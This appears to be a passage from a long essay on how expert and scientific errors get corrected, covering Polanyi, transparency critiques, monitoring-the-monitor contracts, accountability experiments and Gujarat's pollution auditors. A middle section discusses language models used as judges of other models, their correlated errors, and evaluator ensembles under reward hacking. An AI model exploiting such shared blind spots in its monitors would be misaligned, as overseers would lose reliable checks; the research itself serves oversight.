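The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case against placing any authority over scientists. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) imagines several people hurrying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle. If each takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, hardly any of those pieces will fit together. They do much better around one table, where each can watch for openings created by the others' pieces. A supervisor who directed every move would slow the group to the speed of one person. Polanyi argues that scientists coordinate as the people at the table do, by reading one another's results and choosing their next problem accordingly.

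Polanyi also explains how scientists keep up standards through an authority "established between scientists, not above them". No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but each can judge some neighbouring fields. A chemist can assess some of a physicist's work, and a physicist some of an astronomer's, so chains of overlapping competence cover the whole of science. Through these chains, scientists control appointments, grants and publication.

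Chains of this kind become less reliable as they get longer. If scientists in each field judge the next field correctly 95 per cent of the time, all ten judgements in a chain will be correct only about 60 per cent of the time. Polanyi's network contains many chains, which helps if they fail independently but does not protect against a mistaken assumption that scientists everywhere share.

One of Polanyi's own examples shows how mutual control works. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave up energies of as much as a hundred electron volts. If true, Polanyi says, this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault in the experiment, but they did not believe the result, and nobody thought the experiment worth repeating. Polanyi thinks they missed nothing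 by ignoring it. They saved themselves a great deal of work, but they did not try to diagnose what had gone wrong, and scientists who dismiss results because they are implausible will sometimes dismiss a correct one.

Einstein and other leading scientists rejected Polanyi's own early theory of how gases cling to solid surfaces, and it took many years to gain acceptance. Polanyi still defended the discipline that had kept it out. In *The Republic of Science* he admits that scientific opinion may suppress original work for a time, but he accepts the risk because he sees no other protection against cranks and frauds.

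Polanyi's opponents were British scientists of the 1930s and 1940s who wanted to direct research towards social needs, some of them with Soviet planning as their model. His jigsaw analogy is a good argument against a central planner, because no planner can know as much as all the helpers together. It is much weaker against an inspector who asks a helper, after she has placed a piece, how she knows that it fits. The analogy also makes science look a little more reliable than it is. Scientists have to judge whether a result fits, which is not a matter of judgment with a jigsaw piece, and some have a financial interest in the answer. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes seriously Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science but would state his main conclusions more moderately.

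### What happens to experts who must explain themselves

An inspector's question may still do damage, depending on how people respond. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned that people who know everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". Head teachers, for instance, may write references too bland to help an employer. She concluded that transparency can increase deception and so give the public less reason to trust.

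Invented reasons are especially harmful to error correction. Suppose a technician in the water laboratory, with twenty years' experience, feels that something is wrong with an instrument trace and reruns the batch, but can't say what she saw. If every repeat needs a reason that outsiders will accept, she may write that a vial was cracked. The new reading is right, but anyone who later uses the records to find out why batches go wrong will waste time investigating the vial supplier.

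C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), thinks that O'Neill underestimated the harm. She assumed that experts would go on doing what they thought best and merely misreport their reasons. Nguyen, also a philosopher, argues that a demand for transparency can change what they do:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts have no access to many of the reasons on which experts act.
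3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts, to varying degrees, what experts say and do.

Nguyen's opening premise is close to a definition. Nguyen uses "public transparency" to mean opening expert work to assessment by the general public or its non-expert representatives, such as legislators, so assessment by other specialists does not count.

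The argument depends mainly on the premise that experts act on reasons non-experts cannot access. Some of these reasons are explicit but take training to assess, such as whether a researcher tried many statistical analyses and reported only the one that worked. Others are tacit. A good paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention, from its colour, movement and eye contact, without being able to give a rule. It is hard to deny that such skills exist, but their accuracy is a separate question. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas in about twenty studies, and in almost all of them the formulas did at least as well. Outsiders who make experts follow explicit rules may therefore sometimes make them more accurate. Nguyen accepts that tacit judgement leaves room for bias and corruption as well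 as skill, and that non-experts have great difficulty telling these apart.

Experts are under pressure to give simple reasons only if non-experts insist on following the reasoning, and often non-experts can judge the result instead. Nguyen calls this a litmus test. For example, anybody can see whether a bridge stays up. A paediatrician need not explain how she judges a baby at a glance if the hospital counts how many of the babies she sent home came back seriously ill. But non-experts may confidently choose a bad test. Charity Navigator, an American organisation, for years rated charities mainly on how little they spent on running costs. This measure looked sensible to donors, but it pushed charities into employing too few people to do their work well.

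Nguyen distinguishes several degrees of distortion. The technician who blames a cracked vial is practising deception. Under closer supervision, she might rerun a batch only when she can find a genuine reason that outsiders will accept, which he calls limitation. In the worst case, guidance, she stops looking at the shape of the trace and considers only the official criteria. Lying becomes harder once supervisors can verify the reasons, so stricter control may solve the problem O'Neill described but cause the one that worries Nguyen.

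He supports this last step with historical and sociological studies. For over a century, the US Army Corps of Engineers chose its projects by weighing many considerations, most of them unquantified. Members of Congress kept accusing it of favouring particular districts, and the Corps defended itself with cost-benefit analyses, which its engineers eventually adopted as their main guide. American law schools changed in a similar way after a magazine began to rank them. Administrators at first balanced the rankings against other aims, but within a decade most had made a high rank their chief goal.

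These cases show that experts can adopt an outsider's measure as their own aim. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Nguyen deliberately picked stark examples, nearly all involving a single number for outsiders to watch. They also do not show that the Corps chose worse projects afterwards, or that Congress was wrong to suspect favouritism.

### Answering to other experts, and for the checks rather than the judgement

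Nguyen prefers oversight by other experts, which he calls the gentlest form of surveillance. Specialists can follow most of one another's reasons, although they may misunderstand another group's instruments and habits. But the public must then trust the overseers. Expert regulators often hope for a well-paid job later in the industry they regulate. If they also have to justify themselves in terms that everyone can follow, they face the same pressure to simplify as the experts they oversee.

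O'Neill described a similar tension between informed and independent judgement. People who know a subject well are often too involved to judge it fairly, and people who could judge it fairly know too little. In a narrow specialism, the few competent judges may all be friends or rivals. Polanyi's account of science suggests a solution he did not intend. If scientists can judge neighbouring fields, an inspector can come from one of those fields, with enough knowledge to ask good questions and fewer colleagues to protect. Bringing in someone from the same field in another country is not enough, judging by the foreign scientists who rallied to the L'Aquila commission. They would count as an outside authority over the commission, but not over the profession they shared with it.

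Another reply is that experts should answer for how they work, not for each judgement they reach. Psychological experiments give this some support, since people who expect to justify how they decided often take more care than people who must justify only the outcome. But the idea is ambiguous, because requiring a doctor to give reasons for each prescription is also a demand about process. Nguyen considers that demand more intrusive than counting the patients who recover. Asking how the doctor's judgements are checked is far less intrusive. For example, an inspectorate can ask the water laboratory whether its check samples come from another supplier, and whether it recalls certificates after finding a fault, without asking the technician what she saw in the trace.

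The inspectorate can also send the laboratory samples whose lead content only the inspectorate knows. This back-check needs no explanations, and regulators in many countries require something like it. However, it does not catch errors within its tolerance. American drinking-water rules have long accepted results within 30 per cent of the true amount of lead in such tests, so the laboratory with the evaporated solution, whose readings were a fifth too low, would have passed.

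In *Citizen Knowledge*, Lisa Herzog (2024), a philosopher at the University of Groningen, objects to relying on external control alone because it treats experts as purely self-interested and likely to behave well only when they might be caught. She points out that experts make far more decisions than anyone could check. Every choice of method involves some value judgement, and an overseer would have to repeat the work to examine them all. Close control can also weaken experts' willingness to do the right thing and lead to a cycle of evasion and tighter checks. People who want to discredit experts can also use demands for accountability to attack them. In 2009 somebody leaked the emails of climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics quoted them out of context as proof of manipulated data.

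Herzog would therefore combine accountability with trustworthiness. In her account, trustworthy experts accept a moral duty to the people who depend on them and deserve blame if they betray it. She describes the relationship between experts and society as a partnership in which both sides discuss what each owes the other and formal sanctions are a last resort. For example, a rule requiring experts to declare conflicts of interest works best when members of the profession believe in the principle behind it.

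Herzog is surely right that control has limits. Whether somebody tightens the cap on a bottle at six in the evening depends on that person's conscientiousness, because no inspector will be there. But outsiders still have to find out which experts are trustworthy. Buyers of Volkswagen's diesel cars could not inspect the motives of its engineers, and only measurements on the road revealed the deception. Herzog also wants laws against blatant abuse and institutions that make experts answer to people with different kinds of knowledge. Her argument therefore counts against the view that an outside authority is sufficient, but leaves open whether one is necessary.

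### Demanding reasons, punishing and overruling

An outside authority may have the power to demand reasons from a system, punish it, or overrule its findings. It may have only some of these powers, and the arguments apply differently to each.

The strongest case is for giving outsiders the power to demand reasons. Polanyi's jigsaw analogy doesn't count against this, because asking a helper about a piece she has already placed leaves her free to choose the next one. O'Neill and Nguyen give good grounds for limiting the power. The questioners should be competent, and the hearing should be private where publicity would only lead experts to invent reasons. An expert who cannot describe what she saw should be allowed to say so and show how often she has been right. Outsiders need this power most where insiders gain from an error and other people are harmed by it, or where a whole profession may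 share a prejudice. Where neither is likely, it is too strong to say that correctors must answer to outsiders. Pure mathematicians, for example, have no outside inspectors, and nobody thinks this makes their theorems less reliable.

Punishment is more dangerous to accuracy, because experts who fear it may say as little as possible or issue a warning every time. After L'Aquila, many scientists wrongly believed that a court had convicted their colleagues for an unsuccessful prediction, and even a false belief could have this effect. The power to punish is therefore easier to defend when it applies to conduct, such as refusing to answer, hiding data or neglecting a required check. An inspectorate could reasonably suspend the laboratory's licence for testing its instrument only against its own bottle, even if every reading that month was right, but it should not do so over an honest mistake that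 the laboratory reports and repairs.

The objections rule out a general power to overrule findings. Officials who could raise a reading of 9.6 to 12 because they suspected a fault could also lower a reading of 12 to 9.6, and Michigan's regulator did something close to this when it had samples dropped from Flint's results. Governments that impose scientific doctrines for political reasons use the same power on a larger scale. An authority that doubts a finding would do better to order a fresh test, or to publish its own measurement and method so that others can compare the two measurements.

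Douglas gives elected politicians the final say over decisions based on a finding, but not over the finding itself. A minister may accept what scientists report about climate change and still put cheap energy first, provided the minister says so openly and voters can respond at the next election.

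## Models of error correction and of who checks the checkers

Correction can keep a field's stock of errors from growing indefinitely. Suppose, for illustration, that a field accepts 100 claims a year, of which 10 are false. Each year, somebody notices a given existing error with probability 0.3, then finds its cause with probability 0.5, and then repairs it with probability 0.8. The chance that the error is corrected that year is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. The field removes 12 per cent of its existing errors each year and adds 10 new ones, so the stock levels off at 10/0.12, or about 83 errors.

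After fifty years the field has accepted 5,000 claims, and about 1.7 per cent of them are false. Without correction, 10 per cent would be false. But an error still lasts more than eight years on average.

Because the probabilities multiply, a field gains most from perfecting its weakest step. If detection were certain, the stock of errors would fall to 25, whereas if repair were certain, it would fall only to 67. If any step has probability zero, errors accumulate without limit, however good the other steps are. Halving the number of new false claims reduces the stock as much as doubling the rate of detection.

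The example leaves out false corrections, which matter more as the record grows. Once the field has 5,000 claims, checkers who wrongly overturn 0.2 per cent of the sound ones each year create about 10 errors, as many as the researchers do.

Without correction, the number of errors keeps rising, but the false share stays at 10 per cent. Someone who can tolerate one wrong claim in eight can therefore rely on this field even if it never corrects anything, while someone who needs 95 per cent accuracy cannot. Drift raises the false share. Suppose that 2 per cent of true claims become false each year, as happens to advice about antibiotics when bacteria become resistant. Without correction, a twenty-year-old claim has only about a 60 per cent chance of being true, and the chance keeps falling. If the field keeps repairing 12 per cent of its errors a year, the false share among old claims settles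 near 14 per cent. A field whose subject matter changes must therefore correct its old claims or let them expire, however accurate they were at first.

### When two checkers miss the same error

The obvious way to catch more errors is to add a second checker. Suppose one checker misses 10 per cent of errors and another misses 5 per cent. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.5 per cent of the time, or 5 times in 1,000. If every error that escapes the better checker also escapes the other, both miss 50 in 1,000, and the weaker checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that covers the cases in between:

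P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. In this example, even with a correlation of 0.3, about 25 errors in 1,000 get past both checkers, five times as many as if the misses were independent.

Companies and researchers increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters how often the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choice among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did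 more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Weaker models scored too well because the key contained many of the same mistakes. Better models lost marks on questions they got right but the marking model got wrong. This kind of checker is least useful for assessing a system more capable than itself.

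Adding more models as judges does not help much when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to classify the relation between two sentences, such as whether one followed from the other. The test had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. With an average error correlation of r, k judges are worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding any number of similar models could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges with the same accuracy.

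An answer counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the majority of the 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items. That ambiguity cannot fully explain the result, because the panel was worth only two independent votes on another test with clearer answers. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth nearly six independent votes on the original items, although this estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

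Other tasks give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

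With three or more checkers, even the correlation between every pair can be misleading. Suppose a report contains equal numbers of wrong units, dates, names and sums. Ann, Ben and Carla all overlook wrong units. Ann also overlooks wrong dates, Ben wrong names and Carla wrong sums. Each misses half of the errors, and any two both miss a quarter, as two independent checkers would. But a quarter of the errors also get past all three, twice as many as would get past three independent checkers.

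Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of competition mathematics questions. The study found that on 5.2 per cent of the questions, every model failed, although the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 per cent. No method of choosing among the models' answers could therefore score above 94.8 per cent. The finding rests on 17 problems, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them, since AI benchmarks do contain errors.

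Using AI reviewers from different model families, as Törnberg proposes, may therefore help less than hoped. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 openly available models, using each model's internal activity to tell whether it classed a claim as true or false. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models in a pair accepted the same false claim nearly as often (8.9 per cent of the time against 9.8). With another method of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than their family.

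People can also lose their independence by reading someone else's answer first. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models engineers who use AI to look for hazards in machines such as care robots. An engineer who starts from the AI's list may spend most of the time verifying it and doubt any hazard not on it. Suppose the AI finds 60 per cent of the hazards and an engineer working separately finds 70 per cent. If their misses are independent, their combined list covers 88 per cent. If reading the AI's list first halves the engineer's chance of finding what it left out, coverage falls to 74 per cent. The model rests on estimates, not on an experiment with safety engineers, but Siddique's recommendation that the two work separately and merge their lists afterwards takes little extra effort.

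### When repeating a study leads to the wrong answer

Even independent checkers can mislead a field if only some of their results are published. Romero tested self-correction by simulating communities in which laboratories repeat an experiment exactly and pool the published results. Romero varied the laboratories' resources, the experimenters' biases and the norms that decide which results are published.

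Simulations of this kind typically assume a true difference between two groups of 0.41 standard deviations, a common size in psychology. A well-funded laboratory tests 156 people per group and detects the difference 95 per cent of the time. A poorly funded one tests 36 per group and detects it 40 per cent of the time. If every laboratory publishes every result, the pooled estimate approaches 0.41 even when all of them are poorly funded.

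The outcome changes if journals print only statistically significant results, meaning those that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real difference. With 36 people per group, a difference must be at least about 0.47 to be significant, which is larger than the true difference. Every published study that finds the effect therefore exaggerates it, and the pooled estimate settles at about 0.65. Further replications make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to the true difference.

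If there is no real difference, significant results in opposite directions cancel out. But if researchers also hold back results that go against their expectations, the errors all point the same way. The pooled estimate is then about 0.55 for poor laboratories and 0.25 for well-funded ones, so better funding reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Publishing more of the non-significant results helps more than funding does. If journals published even a quarter of them, the exaggeration in the poor laboratories' estimates would fall by roughly half.

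The simulated communities are simplified, since their members never redesign an experiment or grow suspicious of a literature that reports no failures, as real scientists sometimes do. But these researchers repeat everything faithfully and still end up with the wrong answer, which refutes the idea that repetition alone is enough to correct a field.

In *Who Should Do Replication Labor?*, Romero considers who should repeat experiments. If one scientist repeats an experiment ten times, chance errors shrink as much as if ten scientists each repeated it once. But a bias in that scientist's method would affect all ten results, whereas ten scientists with no stake in the outcome are less likely to share a bias. Romero reports that in psychology, the original team or an overlapping one has done about half of all replications, and that these succeed more often than those by other teams.

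Science mainly rewards whoever makes a discovery first, which leaves little credit for anyone who confirms it. Romero therefore proposes a separate career for "confirmation researchers", whose promotion would not depend on whether they obtained positive results. This would remove a motive for bias but would not give them a reason to be careful, because a researcher who reports the expected figures without running the experiment may look as productive as one who runs it. Their work would therefore need checking too, as presumably would the work of whoever checked it.

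### Guarding the guardians

In a satire about husbands who set guards over their wives, the Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, treated this as a general problem of enforcement. Economists often study games in which people choose only among permitted moves. Hurwicz added forbidden moves, such as taking bribes, and asked whether people would gain from them. On this view, a rule for inspectors works only if breaking it is less attractive than obeying it. If that requires a second inspector, the second needs a third, and so on, but the supply of inspectors is finite.

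Hurwicz thought that the series of checkers could end in several ways. Some people with power or standing are honest and will use their influence to keep others in line; he called them "intervenors". Voters can dismiss elected supervisors who tolerate corruption. Ambition can also lead officials to act against it. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Unelected higher judicial officials organised a sting and had the corrupt members arrested, which helped the officials' careers.

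Hurwicz called his evidence "casual empiricism", and it shows only that the series of checkers can stop, not how often it does. Voters and ambitious officials need a way to discover bribery. Inspectors in particular can neglect their work without leaving a trace.

David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes a contract for this case, in which monitoring takes effort and only the monitor knows what she saw. The solution is to plant some faults secretly. Suppose an inspector reads safety files for a regulator, and reading one properly takes effort that she values at 10 dollars. If nearly all the files are in order, she can approve them unread and nearly always be right, so paying her for accurate reports would give her little reason to read them. The regulator therefore has a serious fault planted in one of every 100 files. It pays her 1,200 dollars for each planted fault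 she reports and charges her 20 dollars for each false alarm.

If careful reading catches 90 per cent of the planted faults, it earns her an average of 10.80 dollars a file, or 80 cents after subtracting the cost of her effort. Approving everything unread earns nothing. Flagging everything unread earns 12 dollars a file in bonuses but costs her 19.80 in charges. Careful reading is now her most profitable option, even though the regulator never watches her read.

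This scheme requires a small number of deliberate faults. It can get as close as one likes to the desired conduct without reaching it exactly, which Rahman calls "virtual enforcement". In the example, the regulator could plant a fault in only one file in 1,000, but would then have to offer a bonus of more than 11,000 dollars. A bonus that large gives the inspector a strong reason to find out where the faults are, perhaps by paying whoever planted them.

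Back-checks serve a similar purpose without planted faults. A second tester repeats a random sample of the checker's real work, as happened with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Planted faults have the advantage of working even when real ones are rare, but they must resemble real faults, including kinds the planter has not thought of. Both methods also need somebody honest to run them and pay the rewards. Rahman's contract makes one monitor trustworthy, provided whoever offers the contract honors it.

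### Chains and circles of checkers

If checkers made only honest mistakes, a short chain would be enough. If each one catches 90 per cent of the errors that earlier checkers let through, three in succession leave one error in 1,000. But if they all share a blind spot that covers 2 per cent of errors, a chain of any length will leave at least 20 in 1,000.

Dishonest checkers are harder to deal with. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, assumes that guardians have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can make a corrupt deal. Suppose a laboratory would lose $1 million if its inspector reported a fraud, and the inspector would earn a $10,000 bonus for reporting it. The laboratory can offer her $100,000 to keep quiet, and both are better off. Her supervisor could threaten her with a large fine, but she can offer him a share of the bribe.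 Strulovici concludes that if rewards and punishments have an upper limit, the answer to Juvenal's question of who will guard the guardians is "no one".

The conclusion assumes that everyone in the chain is willing to bargain and that neighbours know who will check them, which suggests that a real system has to change these conditions. An honest person anywhere in the chain may refuse the bargain. Neighbours will also find it difficult to strike one if they do not know who will check them, or if a checker from elsewhere may repeat the work without warning. Adding another permanent supervisor who deals with the same people every year changes neither condition.

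Hurwicz also described an arrangement with no top level. One guard watches a treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third, so three guards are enough for each to be watched. He added that the circle succeeds if being watched makes a guard behave truthfully, but this assumes a large part of what needed proving.

Whether guards who watch one another in a circle stay honest can depend on what they expect of one another. Suppose each guard could steal 5 gold coins, and an honest neighbour would catch half of all thefts and impose a fine of 20. The average fine for a theft would then be 10, so a guard would steal only if they expected the neighbour to be corrupt. The circle can therefore stay honest or corrupt for years under the same rules. It is also open to retaliation. If the second guard reports the first, the first could use a hold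 over the third to have the second punished, because the third has a hold over the second.

The circle nevertheless removes an important objection to the outside-authority claim, that it requires a final authority who answers to nobody. A court can review a regulator, auditors can examine the court's accounts, and a legislature can question the auditors and face the voters. Each body can be an outside authority over the one it checks, but this depends as much on who controls money and appointments as on formal powers. If the regulator chose the judges who reviewed its decisions, the court would still check the regulator on paper but would no longer be an outside authority.

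### Knowing how accurate a checker is

People who check one another's work can all be honest and still all be wrong. For example, if three water laboratories test one another's samples but buy their calibration solution from the same careless supplier, their results can agree and still be wrong. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes the underlying circularity in software that identifies misinformation. The designers need to know that the software selects reliably to know that its choices are correct, and vice versa.

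The paper's remedy is to let many people who pass on expert knowledge contest one another's judgements, instead of making one system the arbiter. This helps when they make different mistakes, but does little about a mistake they all share, because nobody has a reason to object.

Agreement between very different methods is good evidence because few errors would affect both in the same way. The kilogram is an example. Until 2019 it was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. When metrologists compared the cylinder with its official copies around 1990, they found that the masses had drifted apart by roughly 50 micrograms in a century, but they could not tell whether the copies had gained mass or the cylinder had lost some. The present definition uses a constant of nature. Scientists adopted it after two very different methods gave closely matching values for the constant. One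 method was based on electromagnetic force and the other on counting the atoms in a silicon sphere.

Agreement between similar checkers is much weaker evidence because they can all make the same mistake. If three judges should give an essay 5, 6 and 7 points but each adds 2 because it is long, their scores are 7, 8 and 9. The spread is the same as it would be without the extra points, so no one can detect the mistake from the scores alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves more generally that, without an external reference or further assumptions, AI judges' scores and disagreements cannot reveal an error common to all of them.

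The reference itself may share the judges' error, for instance when human graders also favour long essays. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) gives a method for estimating how much error the judges and the reference share. The estimate depends on the assumption that a single common factor accounts for all the shared error, an assumption the paper acknowledges is untestable.

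Researchers can prove that some errors exist without knowing which answers are right. Gorbett and colleagues give checkers pairs of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A checker that accepts both has made a mistake, even if nobody knows which statement is true. Suppose two checkers examine 100 such pairs. Both accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those both also accept the true one. The 6 contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6 per cent, although the actual rate is 10 per cent.

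The other 4 errors produce no contradiction, because accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one is consistent. In the models' written answers, contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors, after the researchers had corrected for a tendency to say yes. The method is weakest on models that developers have trained to be consistent. Their remaining errors will rarely show up as contradictions, so the results might seem more reassuring than they should.

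The mathematician George Pólya described a method for estimating the total number of errors. Two proofreaders read the same book separately. The first finds 30 misprints, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second has therefore found 60 per cent of the first one's misprints. If that is also her success rate on the whole book, her 24 misprints are 60 per cent of the total, which must be about 40. Together they have found 36, so about 4 remain. But if the book also contains 20 misprints of a sort that neither can see, the lists will be the same and the estimate will still be 40. The method is therefore too optimistic when the proofreaders share blind spots, as is relying on a unanimous panel whose members share them.

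In some fields it is unclear what a complete set of correct answers would be. Siddique points out that an unexpected movement of a robot's arm may be minor in a supervised factory but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Experienced engineers analysing the same machine will also divide it up differently and list different hazards, without any of them having made a mistake. A supervisor can plant known hazards in a test case and count how many each engineer finds, but nobody can confirm before the robot goes into use that a list for the real machine is complete. Some omissions emerge only when the robot has an accident, possibly years after the engineers settled its design.

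## Experiments and natural experiments on checkers made answerable

Hurwicz and Rahman reasoned about how inspectors would behave if somebody tested their work or changed their pay. Other researchers have observed how people behave, first volunteers in laboratories and then professional checkers: pollution auditors in India, and bond raters and accountants in the United States.

### What an audience does to judgement

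In 1983 the American psychologist Philip Tetlock gave volunteers the evidence from a criminal case and asked them how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others read it last. Volunteers who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Those told before reading that they would have to justify it avoided this mistake, but those told only afterwards made it too.

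Sixteen years later, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the many experiments of this kind in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They asked when having to answer for a judgement reduces people's biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. They concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under specific conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason for asking, and be more interested in how people reached a judgement than in the judgement itself.

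If any of these conditions is missing, people have an easier way to cope. Tetlock and two colleagues showed this in 1989 by asking students for their thoughts on contested political issues. Students who expected to explain themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted towards that side's positions. Those who did not know their questioner's views considered more of the arguments on both sides. Students who had already put their opinion on record did neither, and instead thought of reasons why they were right.

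Timing matters, which is an argument for standing institutions. A commission of inquiry set up after a disaster questions people who have already committed themselves, and it should expect them to defend what they did. If the water laboratory's chemist always knows that an inspector may ask about any certificate, she has a reason to think carefully before she signs one. The inspector's views matter too, because a chemist who knows that the inspectorate wants a high pass rate can satisfy it without thinking.

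Effort also doesn't make up for not knowing which information matters. In another experiment from 1989, Tetlock and a colleague asked volunteers to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made their predictions more cautious, and the effect was larger among volunteers who had to justify their predictions. These volunteers tried to take all the information into account, including the irrelevant facts.

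Later studies suggest that the laboratory results do not transfer easily to other people and tasks. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Staff who had to answer for their decisions sometimes favoured whatever would be acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's account, but it also suggests that their best case seldom arises at work, where most employees know what their superiors want to hear.

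The advantage of accountability for process over accountability for results has proved particularly fragile. In 2011 Bart de Langhe and two colleagues found that process accountability led to better judgement than results accountability in simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not in tasks where the meaning of one clue depended on another. In a later ten-month tournament that Tetlock helped to run, more than a thousand people forecast world events. Those who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and their lead grew over time, though the second group was better at sharing useful knowledge with others. Accountability for accuracy probably worked better there because forecasters could learn from their scores, whereas volunteers in a one-hour experiment get no feedback. If so, an authority should hold people accountable for results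 when the answers come quickly, and for methods when the answers take years.

None of these later studies repeated an earlier experiment exactly, so they limit the original findings without refuting them. Another reason for caution is that most of the experiments in the 1999 review date from a time when psychologists did not register their plans in advance and journals strongly preferred positive results. Romero's simulated communities exaggerated their findings under the same conditions. Laboratory volunteers also rarely gain anything by giving a wrong answer, so accountability might correct their carelessness and still fail with people who earn money by misreporting.

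### Gujarat's pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors could earn money this way. Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure what comes out of the drains and boiler stacks, and report to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some 480 dollars) for an audit. Proper sampling and analysis at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

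Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and chose about half of them at random. For these factories they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so that it could no longer shop for a lenient one.
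2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the factory.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

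The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to take a second measurement at a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors that this might happen. They could then check the auditors' reports against a second measurement under both systems.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with less than a fifth of the colleges' readings. Careless measurement would have scattered the readings in both directions. The auditors were inventing figures that looked legal without looking suspiciously good. They seem to have invented figures even for some very clean factories, because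 making up a number was cheaper than measuring one.

Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56 per cent of readings within the limit at the ordinary factories, while the auditors reported 84 per cent. At the factories in the new system, the colleges found about 62 per cent and the auditors reported 67 per cent. The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance.

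Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year, and the same firm reported higher pollution at factories in the new system than at ordinary ones. This makes it unlikely that the difference arose only because honest auditors were keener to join the new system. The same firms were fairly truthful or quite untruthful depending on who paid them and who might return to measure again, which counts against relying mainly on choosing trustworthy experts to secure accuracy.

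Duflo and colleagues also measured whether better auditing led to cleaner factories. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the comparison group. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest factories. The estimate is partly driven by a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

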